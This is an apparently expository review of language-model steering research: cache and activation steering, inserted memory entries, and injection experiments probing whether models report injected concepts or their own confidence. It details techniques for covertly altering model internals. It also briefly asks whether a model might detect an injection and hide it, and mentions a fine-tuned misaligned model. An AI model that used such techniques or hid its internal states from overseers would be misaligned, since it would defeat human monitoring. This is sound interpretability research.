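The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests. ARC-Challenge has school science questions and PIQA has questions about everyday physical tasks. The prompted runs add "Let's think step by step".

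| Model and test | Unsteered | Prompted | Activation steering | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Challenge | 74.32 | 77.13 | 74.23 | 79.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 83.11 | 84.98 | 84.64 | 85.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PIQA | 69.42 | 76.93 | 72.31 | 73.34 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, GSM8K | 17.44 | 24.94 | 23.81 | 18.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 76.34 | 77.56 | 76.50 | 75.81 |

Across six models and four tests, cache steering beat the unsteered model in 20 of 24 cases and beat activation steering in 19. It beat a five-word instruction in the prompt in 13, so the two were roughly level. In these runs the models always chose the most probable token. When they sampled tokens at random, cache steering beat the unsteered model in only 14 of 24 cases, and for only one of the six models on GSM8K.

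The models probably had little to gain on GSM8K because they already reason in writing on such problems. Steering lengthened Llama-3.2-3B's answers from 171 to 179 tokens on GSM8K, but from 190 to 301 on ARC-Challenge. More reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. When asked how the windshield wiper helped people, the unsteered Llama-3.2-1B correctly chose safer driving in bad weather. The steered model reasoned at length that wipers saved drivers from stopping and starting the car, and answered incorrectly.

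The comparison with activation steering somewhat favours cache steering. Belitsky and colleagues tuned activation steering over three strengths and a few middle layers, but kept the numbers of prompt pairs and examples fixed. For cache steering, they also tuned those numbers for each model and test.

Changing the settings of cache steering can change accuracy by more than the method gains, although they describe it as robust to those settings. In the main experiment, steering raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 53.67% to 55.03%. Changing the number of solved examples per prompt moved its accuracy between 52.4% and 55.8%, and value strengths above 8 pushed it below 52%, which is worse than without steering.

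Steering helped Llama-3.1-70B more on difficult tests. On competition mathematics problems, steering raised accuracy from 66.22% to 73.63%, while prompting lowered it to 62.68%. Using both gave 64.95%, slightly below the unsteered score. On graduate-level science questions, steering and prompting each raised accuracy from 40.40% to 44.95%, and using both raised it to 47.98%.

Cache steering can also control the style of a model's reasoning. When steered with vectors from worked solutions in five styles, a 360-million-parameter model used the intended style in 95% of answers for both numbered steps and chains of "if" and "then", and in 90% for analogies. But it did so in only 35% for a stated strategy followed by its execution, and 15% for deductions with labels in brackets. Each figure comes from 20 questions.

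### Whether the effect builds up

Belitsky and colleagues argue that the effect of activation steering can build up, because the method adds the vector again at every new token and each addition affects later layers and tokens. They conclude that cache steering eliminates this buildup, since a cache entry doesn't change after it is edited.

That is true of the edited token but not of the tokens after it, whose own entries change too. For instance, the neutral token attends to the edited entry in the first layer, which shifts the query it uses to attend to another edited entry in the second. Every generated word then attends to both the edited entries and the altered entries of the words before it.

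A rough model that treats the network as a single layer gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose the edit shifts a stored value by $c$. Each new token gives the edited entry a weight of $w$ and gives earlier generated tokens a total weight of $u$. A shift in a token's attention output changes its own stored value by $g$ times as much. If $gu$ is below 1, the shift $x$ in the values of generated tokens settles where

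$$x=g\,(wc+ux),\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{gwc}{1-gu}.$$

With $c=1$, $w=0.1$, $u=0.5$ and $g=1$, the direct effect is 0.1 and the total is 0.2. With $g=1.8$, the direct effect is 0.18 and the total is 1.8, ten times the direct effect. If activation steering shifts every token directly by $a$, the total is $a/(1-gu)$, so the amplification factor is the same. Cache steering has a smaller direct effect because the vector reaches new tokens only through their attention to one entry. That attention tends to fall as the text grows, and most of the effect may then come through the altered entries of earlier words.

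Belitsky and colleagues' failures look like amplification, where a single edit starts a loop that the model's own output then keeps going. In the strategy style, half of the answers they inspected repeated "Strategy:" in a loop, and they suspect that the vector was too strong.

Very brief activation steering can also have lasting effects. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered the residual stream only at the last prompt token, or at that token and the next four. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control that steering every token gives, and did less harm to general ability. It also influenced how models formatted a final answer after a stretch of reasoning, long after the steering had stopped. Zhu and Zhu suggest that a lasting internal state or the generated words themselves could carry the effect forward, but their experiments don't separate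 the two. Doing so would require two runs with identical words but different caches, like the control in the persona experiments.

### What a working vector shows

A vector can change a model's behaviour without resembling anything the model normally uses. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, using residual-stream vectors for two word tasks. A Qwen model turned verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model translated English into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten solved examples and a new word. Shuffling the answers among the examples disrupted the task, and a steering vector at the prompt's last token could restore it.

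For comparison, they copied the last token's states from the intact prompt into the spoiled one, at the steered layer and all later layers. Steering achieved 54% of this effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. But the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical natural difference between the two prompts at the steered layer. Copying the intact prompt's state at that layer alone achieved less than 2% of the effect, and steering vectors of natural size did similarly little. Steering therefore did not work by recreating the intact prompt's state.

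In another experiment, an edit did change a state that the model used. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a hidden bit through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then flipped the internal representation of the written bit without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the flipped bit in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, which would not have happened if the edit had merely pushed the model towards a particular answer.

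Accuracy on ARC-Challenge is a much weaker test of what the cache edit does. Most models there used a value strength of 6, which moves the last token's values six times as far as the average difference between prompts with and without reasoning. However, real examples of reasoning change the cache at many positions, while the edit changes only one. Zhu and Zhu derive how much stronger a single edit has to be to make up for this. To match the effect of adding a vector with strength $\lambda$ at all positions in a set $S$, an edit at position $j$ alone needs the strength

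$$\beta=\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i}{\alpha_j},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight of position $i$. If ten positions receive equal attention, the single edit has to be ten times as strong. The match is exact for one head and one query if only the values change. A strength of 6 could therefore imitate a natural change spread over several tokens, or it could work through an unnatural state as in Shih and colleagues' word tasks. Inserting the actual last-token entry from a prompt with worked reasoning, without enlarging the difference, would help to tell.

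*Knowledge Packs* states that no text could produce its steered caches. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) make the corresponding claim about activations in their title, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. Taken literally, being impossible to produce from text is a weak criterion. There are only finitely many texts of a given length, so almost any small numerical change, even a harmless one, gives a state that none of them produces exactly. The state's distance from natural states and its effect on later layers matter more.

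### Changing only the values

*Knowledge Packs* steers values alone by design. The experimenters built caches from 30 pairs of code examples, one careful version that checks its inputs and handles errors and one careless version. They added the difference between the cached values to another cache:

$$V_{\text{steered}}=V_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(V_{\text{good}}-V_{\text{bad}}),\qquad K_{\text{steered}}=K_{\text{base}} .$$

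Changing the keys in the same way left only 27% of the outputs coherent at $\alpha=1$, compared with 100% when only the values were changed. *Knowledge Packs* attributes this to the keys' rotation, which makes vectors from different positions unsafe to add. That is plausible, but the exponential in the softmax could also contribute. Raising a token's attention score by 3 multiplies its weight before normalisation by about 20, whereas a change to its value affects the output only in proportion to the token's attention weight. Small key edits can be harmless. Belitsky and colleagues got their best result in one series of tests, 56.4%, with a key strength of 0.3.

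The next table gives the average number of defensive coding patterns, out of nine, in answers to 15 programming tasks. Steering used each model's best strength, 2.0 for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama.

| Values changed | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| All layers | 1.93 | 2.47 |
| First third of the layers | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Middle third | 1.93 | 2.27 |
| Last third | 0.67 | 1.47 |
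| None, with the guidance as text in the prompt | 3.67 | 3.80 |

Steering only the middle layers produced the whole gain in Qwen and 80% of it in Llama. The persona swaps also worked best in the middle layers. In both models, though, steering achieved only about 43% of the gain from text in the prompt. Stronger steering didn't close the gap, and at $\alpha=3$ only 20% of Qwen's outputs were valid code.

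These scores are rough because they come from only 15 tasks. Qwen's baseline of 0.60 amounts to nine patterns in total. A second experiment combined the vector with another for well-documented code. Its baseline was 0.40, and the defensive vector alone reached only 1.27 at the same strength. The two vectors together scored 1.67 for defensive patterns, so at least they didn't cancel each other.

Steering can do harm even when the output is valid. *Knowledge Packs* also loaded Qwen's cache with passages that answered 200 questions and added a vector for formal, detailed writing. Without the vector, the model answered 72.5% correctly. Accuracy held steady up to $\alpha=0.7$ but fell to 40.5% at $\alpha=2$, the best strength for code. At $\alpha=0.7$, a score for formality rose from 0.20 to 0.24. Putting the passages and a style instruction in the prompt instead gave a formality score of 0.26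 and 77.5% correct answers.

Other work on activation steering supports the emphasis on values. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that holding all attention scores at their unsteered levels reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83% across three model families. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) found that steering a model's queries redirects its attention, and attributed the loss of general ability to this. Changing only the cached values doesn't redirect attention at first, but it alters the queries of the generated tokens, which then redirect attention.

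### Inserting entries made from text

A steering vector changes an entry that is already in the cache. Adding a new entry can have the same effect on a single query. In the three-token example, the second and third tokens have exponentials of 2.718 and 1 and values of 5 and 3. Replacing both with one entry that has an exponential of 3.718 and a value of 4.462 would leave the output at 2.159. Zhu and Zhu prove a general version, in which changing one existing token reproduces the effect of an added prompt token on a head. The match may fail for a different query, which could weight the second and third tokens differently, because the merged entry fixes their relative weights. Separate entries therefore allow the effect of steering to depend more on what the model is processing.

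Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Inception*, add such entries at selected layers. They run a reminder, such as a description of an assertive person, through the model, then use the model's own matrices to turn the hidden states of the reminder's tokens into keys and values. They store the keys unrotated and compare them with unrotated queries, so the reminder doesn't get further away as the conversation grows. A short calibration picks the layers and heads whose queries best match the reminder. In Qwen3-30B, 5 of 48 layers might hold it, which takes less than an eighth of the storage of a prompt of the same length.

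The method doesn't simply append the entries and let them compete with the rest of the cache. It treats the ordinary cache as one bank and the reminder as another, and gives bank $b$, with $M_b$ entries, the share

$$\pi_b=\frac{e^{\beta_b}}{\sum_{b'}e^{\beta_{b'}}},\qquad \beta_b=\log\!\Big(\frac1{M_b}\sum_{m=1}^{M_b}e^{s_m}\Big)+c_b,$$

where $s_m$ is the score of an entry and $c_b$ an adjustable gain. Dividing by $M_b$ makes a big difference. If 10 reminder entries and 1,000 ordinary ones all have the same score, plain appending gives the reminder about 1% of the attention. This formula gives it 50%, even with no gain. Part of the method's strength may therefore come from extra attention to the reminder, which ordinary prompt text doesn't get.

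The Qwen3 version leaves the ordinary cache unchanged, so it is also not strictly a cache edit. It reads the reminder from separate storage and mixes the attention output from the reminder with the output from the ordinary cache, using an approximate score for the ordinary cache.

Liu and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to steered models. They scored each method by subtracting the average drift in the other traits from the shift in the intended trait. In Llama-3.1-8B, inserted memory scored 0.775, against 0.645 for a prompt and 0.185 for activation steering. In Qwen3, the prompt scored highest, at 0.355, against 0.270 for inserted memory and 0.115 for activation steering. The number of layers needed depended on the trait. One layer was enough to make Qwen3 more agreeable, but making it more neurotic took at least ten.

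In another test, the user asked for a new style halfway through a conversation. On a scale of how far the new style outweighed the old, Qwen3 scored 0.816 with inserted memory, 0.526 with activation steering and 0.438 with a prompt. But the experimenters had fixed the prompt at the start of the conversation, while the memory could change with the request. The result therefore shows that inserted memory is easy to update, but not that it works better than an updated prompt. A language model also rated the replies lower for quality with inserted memory (7.75) than with the prompt (8.54).

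The reminders can also hold longer advice, such as how to approach a type of physics problem. On university physics questions, Qwen3 averaged 73.9% without advice, 75.4% with the advice in the prompt and 76.9% with it in memory. On applied mathematics problems, the model did better with the advice in the prompt (67.3%) than in memory (63.8%), and scored 60.8% without advice. Liu and colleagues calculate that these long texts needed 60 to 118 times less storage in memory than in the prompt, but they counted stored entries and did not measure how much hardware memory was used.

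### Altered entries left by ordinary steering

Ordinary activation steering also leaves altered entries in the cache. Kang and colleagues blame this contamination for the loss of coherence in long conversations. When an experimenter steers every token, later tokens receive the vector directly and also attend to the altered entries. These entries remain even if the experimenter switches the steering off between replies.

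Sun and colleagues describe Kang and colleagues' remedy as a gated change to attention. Such a change still enters the residual stream, so it also affects later cache entries.

A measurement by Sun and colleagues seems to contradict the idea that steering builds up. They steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 24 or 28 and compared each push with how the model had moved by the next token. With the stronger of their two controllers, the model moved back by 98% to 100% of the push, in nearly the opposite direction. They conclude that steering at a single late layer resets at every step.

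The architecture makes such a reset almost inevitable at the layer they measured. The vector changes cache entries only in higher layers, so for a given text, the next token reaches the steered layer unchanged. Contamination can appear only above that layer or through a change in the words, so the measurement can't rule it out.

Long conversations do show a decline, but its cause is less clear. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards particular concepts over 20 turns and kept the cache throughout. With the standard difference-of-means vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36% to 10%, as the model got stuck repeating itself. With a system prompt and no vector, it fell from 91% to 71%. With their own method, which removes variation shared with other concepts from the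 vector, it fell only from 93% to 80%.

That last vector also left altered entries in the cache, so such entries don't always ruin a conversation. The falling scores also don't show how much of the damage the entries caused, because a repetitive reply stays in the transcript as text and makes further repetition more likely. Pinto's procedure reprocesses the transcript at every turn, which removes earlier steering from the entries but keeps the words generated under it. Running the same conversation with and without reprocessing, while keeping the replies fixed, would measure how much the altered entries alone contribute.

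## Asking a model about a concept injected into its earlier turn

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested whether a model can report earlier steering from the altered entries it leaves in the cache. They steered the model during one turn of a conversation, then turned the steering off and asked about it in the next turn, so only the cache could carry information about it.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) ran an earlier form of this test on Anthropic's Claude models. He told a model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, added a concept vector to its residual stream, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, reporting an injection and naming its concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported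 one. But the vector stayed active while the model answered, so the model may have responded to it directly, without using the cache.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed that possibility. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model, and made each vector by contrasting prompts such as "Please talk about cats." and "Please talk about anything." The vector was active during the first turn, which consisted of a message explaining the experiment and a fixed reply. The model then processed the question and the fixed opening of an answer, "The answer is", and the researchers recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

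This design changes the cache by injecting a vector into the residual stream, rather than by editing stored keys or values. The outcome is the same as copying the first turn's whole cache from a steered run into an unsteered one. Like other full swaps, the design can't show which tokens or layers carry the trace of the injection, or whether keys or values do.

### How often the model answered "yes"

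Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested each of four descriptions of the intervention with five background documents and with no document. The accurate description stated that the researcher injects patterns into the model's activations in half the trials. With no document, the injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. With a document that explained how the cache carries information between tokens and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the injection raised this probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

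The document strengthened the injection's effect as well as making "yes" a more acceptable answer in general. By a rough calculation from these averages, the injection raised the log-odds of "yes" by 0.4 without the document and by 4.4 with it. A rise of 0.4 from the 0.8% baseline with the document would have given only about 1.2%.

Latin filler of the same length as the document had only a minor effect with this description, so the result isn't explained by a longer first turn giving the vector more tokens to alter. But the vector was active over the document, so it may have changed how the model processed the claim that introspection is possible. Injecting the concept only after the document would separate that effect from a trace of the concept itself.

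A high rate of "yes" means little if the model also says "yes" without an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore averaged the two kinds of correct answer:

$$A=\tfrac12\big[P(\text{yes}\mid\text{injection})+P(\text{no}\mid\text{no injection})\big].$$

Chance is 50%. With the document, the accurate description gave an $A$ of (39.9 + 99.2)/2, or about 70%. A false description, which said the researcher had fine-tuned the model's weights, gave 84% with the same document. The model was no worse at detecting the injection when the prompt misstated what had been done, so its "yes" can't show that it recognised a change to its activations in particular.

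A vague description also worked well. When the model was asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the result was 68% without a document and 72% to 84% with one. The Latin filler gave the highest result. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues concede that a model could answer this question from the ordinary effect of an active concept, without noticing any intervention.

They repeated the test on two larger models, with three versions of each vector instead of ten. These are the accuracies for the accurate description:

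| Model | No document | Document on introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The document had the opposite effect in Llama, mainly because the model then answered "yes" in 97% of cases without an injection. An accuracy of 37.9% implies that it answered "yes" in about 73% of cases with one, so the injection did affect Llama's answers, but it made "yes" less likely. A single prompt therefore can't measure what a model is able to report. Ferrara's smaller models, which almost never named an injected pain state, might also have done better with another prompt.

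### Which concept, and where the signal fades

In a separate test, the second turn listed the nine concepts and "no injection" in random order, each with a digit, and asked which concept the researcher had injected. A mere tendency to write "truth" would not produce the right digit, because the numbering changed between trials. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues dropped the "no injection" option and calculated the mutual information between the injected concept and the answer,

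$$I=H(\text{answer})-H(\text{answer}\mid\text{injected concept}),$$

where $H$ is the entropy in bits, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. Perfect identification of nine concepts would give $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits. Narrowing them down to three equally likely ones would give 1.58.

The highest value among the 24 prompts was 1.66 bits, from a prompt that combined a poetic description with a document about the history of introspection in psychology. The accurate description gave 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the introspection document. No prompt gave less than 0.52 bits.

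Accuracy varied widely across the nine concepts. With the best prompt, the model picked "programming" in 99.9% of the trials that injected it, "death" in 89% and "truth" in 86%, but never picked "cats" or "bread" correctly. Some of the high figures partly reflect a bias towards certain answers. With the accurate description and its document, the model picked "programming" in 99.7% of the trials that injected it, but "programming" also made up 43% of all answers across the nine concepts. The result for "love" is better evidence, although the model picked it in only 38.9% of the trials that injected it, because "love" made up just 4.8% of all answers.

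Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read these figures at layer 62 of 64, not from the model's final output. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate residual stream as if the network ended there. Information about the concept peaked at layers 61 and 62 and then dropped. The signal for "yes" emerged at about layer 48, a few layers above the injection, came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, and fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

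Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that post-training may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities. Alternatively, such claims may be rare in its training text, or the model may default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the first explanation in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. When they removed a direction associated with refusals from the residual stream of Gemma3-27B, the model's detection rate for injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%.

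A logit-lens reading, like a probe, can pick up information that the model doesn't use to answer, so the fading signal doesn't show that the model detects the injection and hides it.

### Controls for self-report

An injection might push a model towards "yes", or make it less certain of any answer. To check for these effects, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked other questions after the same first turn. For the accurate description, the table gives the largest change in the probability of "yes" across the documents.

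| Question | Example | Largest shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | "Is the Earth a planet?" | under 0.2 |
| No settled answer | "Does pineapple belong on pizza?" | 8.0 |
| Common misconception | "Do snakes have eyelids?" | 25.8 |
| Injected concept | "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?" | 39.1 |

The questions about plain facts are a weaker control than they appear, because the model's probability of answering "yes" starts close to 0% or 100%, where even a large change in log-odds hardly moves it. If that probability starts at 0.001%, the rise of 4.4 in log-odds calculated above would bring it only to about 0.08%.

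In several conditions, answers to questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids (they don't), shifted more than answers to the question about the injection. Part of the effect may therefore come from the injection disturbing answers that the model isn't sure of. With the document on introspection, though, answers to the question about the injection shifted much more than answers to any of the misconception questions. Only four of the questions were about misconceptions.

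Results from other models differ on whether injection creates a general push towards "yes". According to Macar and colleagues, Godet found that steering Mistral-22B shifted the logits about as much for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injection. Godet also found that the model beat chance in a version of the test without "yes" or "no" answers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, injection lowered the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the intermediate layers on plain questions with the answer "no". On the question about injection, it raised that ratio, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even in trials where the model went on to answer "no".

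Lederman and Mahowald also tried a stricter control, using questions that closely resembled the injection question but should get a "no". They asked whether the researcher had injected a different model. At many layers, the steered Qwen model answered "yes" to this as often as to the question about itself, so they based their later analysis on layers where it did not. Even there, at one setting, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of coherent trials, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" more often to the question about itself than to either of these, so a real effect seems to remain, but it is smaller than the raw detection rate. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' control questions don't closely resemble the injection question, and running the same check on their cache design would show how much of the 39.9% remains.

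To test whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced each concept vector with a random vector of equal length. Over 16 prompts, the random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. Random vectors had much of an effect on only one prompt, where they raised the probability by 10.9 points and concept vectors raised it by 45.1.

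So the direction of the vector matters, not just its length. This doesn't show that the concept matters, because a random direction may have little effect on anything the network computes. Lindsey also tested reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning. At a suitable strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected these about as well as the originals. It detected random vectors only when they were much longer, and then in only 9 of 100 trials.

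Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested a cache from another model. They had a version of their model that had become misaligned through fine-tuning process the first turn, and the original model continued from its cache. Responses to the question about injection shifted by only 0.8 points on average, while responses to the questions with no settled answer shifted by 11.9. They don't count this as detection, because the other model's cache changed the answers in general. Without the comparison questions, one could easily have mistaken a shift on a single prompt for self-report.

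### A word that the model did not choose

In Lindsey's other test of past states, the prompts don't mention injection. The experimenter asks the model to read a sentence and give the word that comes to mind, but writes an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. The experimenter then asks whether the model meant to say that or said it by accident. Claude models normally call it an accident.

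Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the vector for "bread" injected before the forced answer. Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, injecting the matching concept reduced the rate of apologies more than injecting a random one did. Injecting it only during the later question had no similar effect, so making "bread" more salient when the model answers that question isn't enough.

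This test also relies on the cache, which the experimenter again changes through the residual stream. The timing control shows that the trace has to be in place before the word.

It is less clear what the model takes from that trace. Lindsey interprets it as consulting an earlier intention to say a word. It could instead be judging anew whether "bread" fits the sentence, using stored states that the injection has made more bread-like. Lindsey treats these as two ends of a range, since the model can attend to anything between the raw text and a finished plan. He also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, so the injection hadn't overwritten the text, but it may have changed the sentence's associations.

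Injections had the strongest effect slightly past the middle of the network, whereas detection worked best about two thirds of the way up. Injecting at the best layer for detection had no effect on the forced word. The two tests therefore probably depend on different mechanisms, and success in one is poor evidence for success in the other.

### Persistence, anomaly or recognition

A model could correctly answer "yes" in several ways. The concept might persist in the cache and influence the answer like any other content. The model might detect that something about the earlier turn is unusual without identifying what. Or it might represent the injected state as its own, as in "I was thinking about bread, and nothing in the text explains why." Only the last is introspection in the strong sense, and the dispute is partly about whether "introspection" should also cover the first two.

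Song, Lederman and colleagues propose in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use a similar definition. In their experiment, the transcript is the same with and without the injection, so someone who reads only the text can't detect the injection better than chance. But a third party with access to the cache might detect it very well using a probe that takes little computation, so whether the model counts as introspecting depends on what the third party may inspect.

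Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that injection experiments meet the condition of privileged access, but they also require the report to come from a representation that is about the model's own processing. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length might detect injections reliably, but, like a thermostat, it would not be monitoring itself.

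To find out what models respond to, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition. They tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept, but they leave its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported injections in these trials too. This alone proves little, because the only other answer available was that nothing had happened, which wasn't quite right either.

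The fairer test offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama then performed close to chance and favoured the answer "injection". Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Gemma-3-27B failed as well. Sensitivity to anything unusual would explain some of these errors. Others look like a fixed preference for one answer, which isn't evidence of detection. Singh and colleagues conclude only that success in the original test can't establish awareness of interventions, not that these models lack it.

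Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that manipulating the text also changes a model's hidden states. A model might have access to those states and still be wrong about where the change came from, just as a person can notice a mood without knowing its cause. Singh and colleagues agree that knowing the source of a state isn't the same as representing it, and that a model could pass their three-way test without any self-monitoring. The injection in Singh and colleagues' test was also active on the question. No one has tested whether models could distinguish the two kinds of manipulation in an earlier turn from the cache alone.

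#### Detecting without identifying

Lederman and Mahowald argue for anomaly detection on other grounds. They tested 821 concepts, far more than Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' nine. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials, and in none of the 30 trials without one. Its best rate for naming the right concept was only 13.9%, at a different layer. "Apple" made up 74.8% of its wrong guesses, and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If detection depended on recognising the concept, wrong guesses should tend to be related to it, but they were not.

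They then stopped the injection at the end of the user's message, so it could influence the answer only through the cache and the words already written. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the injected concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers. Correct names also tended to come later in the answer than wrong ones. For injections at layer 35, they appeared after about 43 words, compared with about 12 for wrong names. This suggests that many of the correct names come from continued steering rather than the initial detection.

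On this view, the 1.66 bits that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report show that the cache retains the concept, but not that the model recognises it as injected, and they accept this. The model has to pick a digit from a shuffled list, which rules out a simple tendency to write the concept's name. But it could still match the list against whatever concept is active in its cache, much as it would match a question to an earlier sentence. They also note that the mutual information was highest with a prompt where detection was at chance.

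The link was weaker than the researchers had hoped. Across the 24 prompts, those that gave more information about the concept also tended to get more "yes" answers after an injection, with a correlation of 0.68. However, the number of "yes" answers after an injection doesn't account for false reports, so it can rise simply because a prompt encourages "yes". The correlations in the two larger models were only 0.23 and 0.19, and neither was statistically significant.

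Anomaly detection can't explain everything either. A signal that only marks something as unusual gives no basis for choosing among nine concepts, yet every prompt yielded some information about the choice. In Lindsey's test, the matching word also had more effect than a random one. The simplest account combines the two explanations, with an anomaly signal making "yes" more likely and the persisting concept guiding the choice from a list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that this combination could produce all their results, and describe their claim as "concept-specific intervention reporting".

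#### A mechanism in one model

Macar and colleagues, a team that includes Lindsey, studied how Gemma3-27B detects injections. They used a tool that breaks the output of each feed-forward layer into many features. Some features in late layers, which they call gates, promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. Many features in earlier layers respond to injected vectors, each to its own range of directions, and suppress the gates. Resetting the gates to their normal activity during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' suppressed activity into runs without an injection made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials.

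For about 23% of the tested pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between the two vectors triggered detection in both directions. This is evidence against a crude push along a single "yes" direction, because reversing the vector would then push the model towards "no". The pattern fits a detector of unusual states. It also fits Lederman and Mahowald's results, since naming the concept depended on largely different, later parts of the network than detecting it.

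Post-training seems to build this detector, or at least make it usable. Gemma's base version reported an injection about as often when there was none (42.3%) as when there was one (39.5% to 41.7%). OLMo-3.1-32B, which has public checkpoints from each training stage, could not distinguish the two cases after training to imitate good answers, but could after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

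The mechanism may not apply to the cache experiment. In Macar and colleagues' tests, the vector was active at the position where the model begins its answer, and disabling whole attention layers had little effect. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' design, the trace can reach that position only through attention. The same gates might still determine the answer, which would explain why the signal fades so late, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have not tested this.

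A detector can also work without representing the model's own state. Singh and colleagues suggest three criteria for better evidence. The signal should respond to various kinds of abnormal processing. Other parts of the network should use it, for instance to express more caution. And it should be separable from simple cues such as the length of a vector.

Shiller (2026) reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection for the review *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December 2026. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors account for much of what looks like introspection. The results are also complicated by models denying that they have mental states because of how they describe themselves as AI. Shiller thinks that definite conclusions can't yet be drawn, and that companies with access to the most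 promising models now have to show that these differ from the open ones.

Outside researchers could gather some of the missing evidence for the cache experiment, because its models are public. They could store the first turn's cache with and without an injection, then swap only some layers, tokens, keys or values between the two versions. If one set of entries restored the "yes" and another restored the choice of concept, detection and persistence would be separate in the cache as well. If the same entries always carried both, the case for a content-free anomaly signal would be weaker.

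## Whether stated confidence is read from a stored assessment

Many services don't reveal a model's token probabilities, so people often gauge an answer's reliability by asking the model how confident it is. The model's reply is a self-report about a state that nobody put there, unlike its detection of injected concepts. Kumaran and colleagues hypothesized that the model automatically assesses each answer and stores the assessment for later (cached retrieval). They tested this against the hypothesis that the model works out its confidence from the question and answer only when asked (just-in-time).

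### The newline and the colon

The main prompt shows Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the answer it gave in an earlier run, followed by a newline. Instructions then list ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ends with "Confidence:", and the model then names a class. Gemma had answered 77.4% of the questions correctly, and a correct answer had about a 71% chance of getting a higher rating than a wrong one.

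The newline can attend to the question and the answer but not to the instructions, so any assessment there comes before the request for a rating. The model starts to state the rating at the colon. If it retrieves a stored assessment, changing the newline's state should change the rating, and should do so at lower layers than changing the colon's state.

In this design the model reads its answer back instead of writing it. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, because the same tokens produce the same states. That holds only if all the preceding text is also the same, but the first run's prompt began with the confidence instructions, while the second run's began by presenting an answer "you previously provided". Ratings from the two runs had a correlation of 0.63. The experiments therefore strictly test whether a model assesses an answer as it reads it.

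### Four changes to the newline's state

Kumaran and colleagues changed the residual stream at one position and one layer at a time. For steering, they subtracted the average state in 25 low-confidence trials from the average in 25 high-confidence ones. All 50 answers were correct, so the resulting vector doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the newline raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. The effect at the colon peaked in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token after the newline had no effect.

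Steering the last token of the answer also worked, but they set that position aside because its state contains the answer itself as well as any assessment of it.

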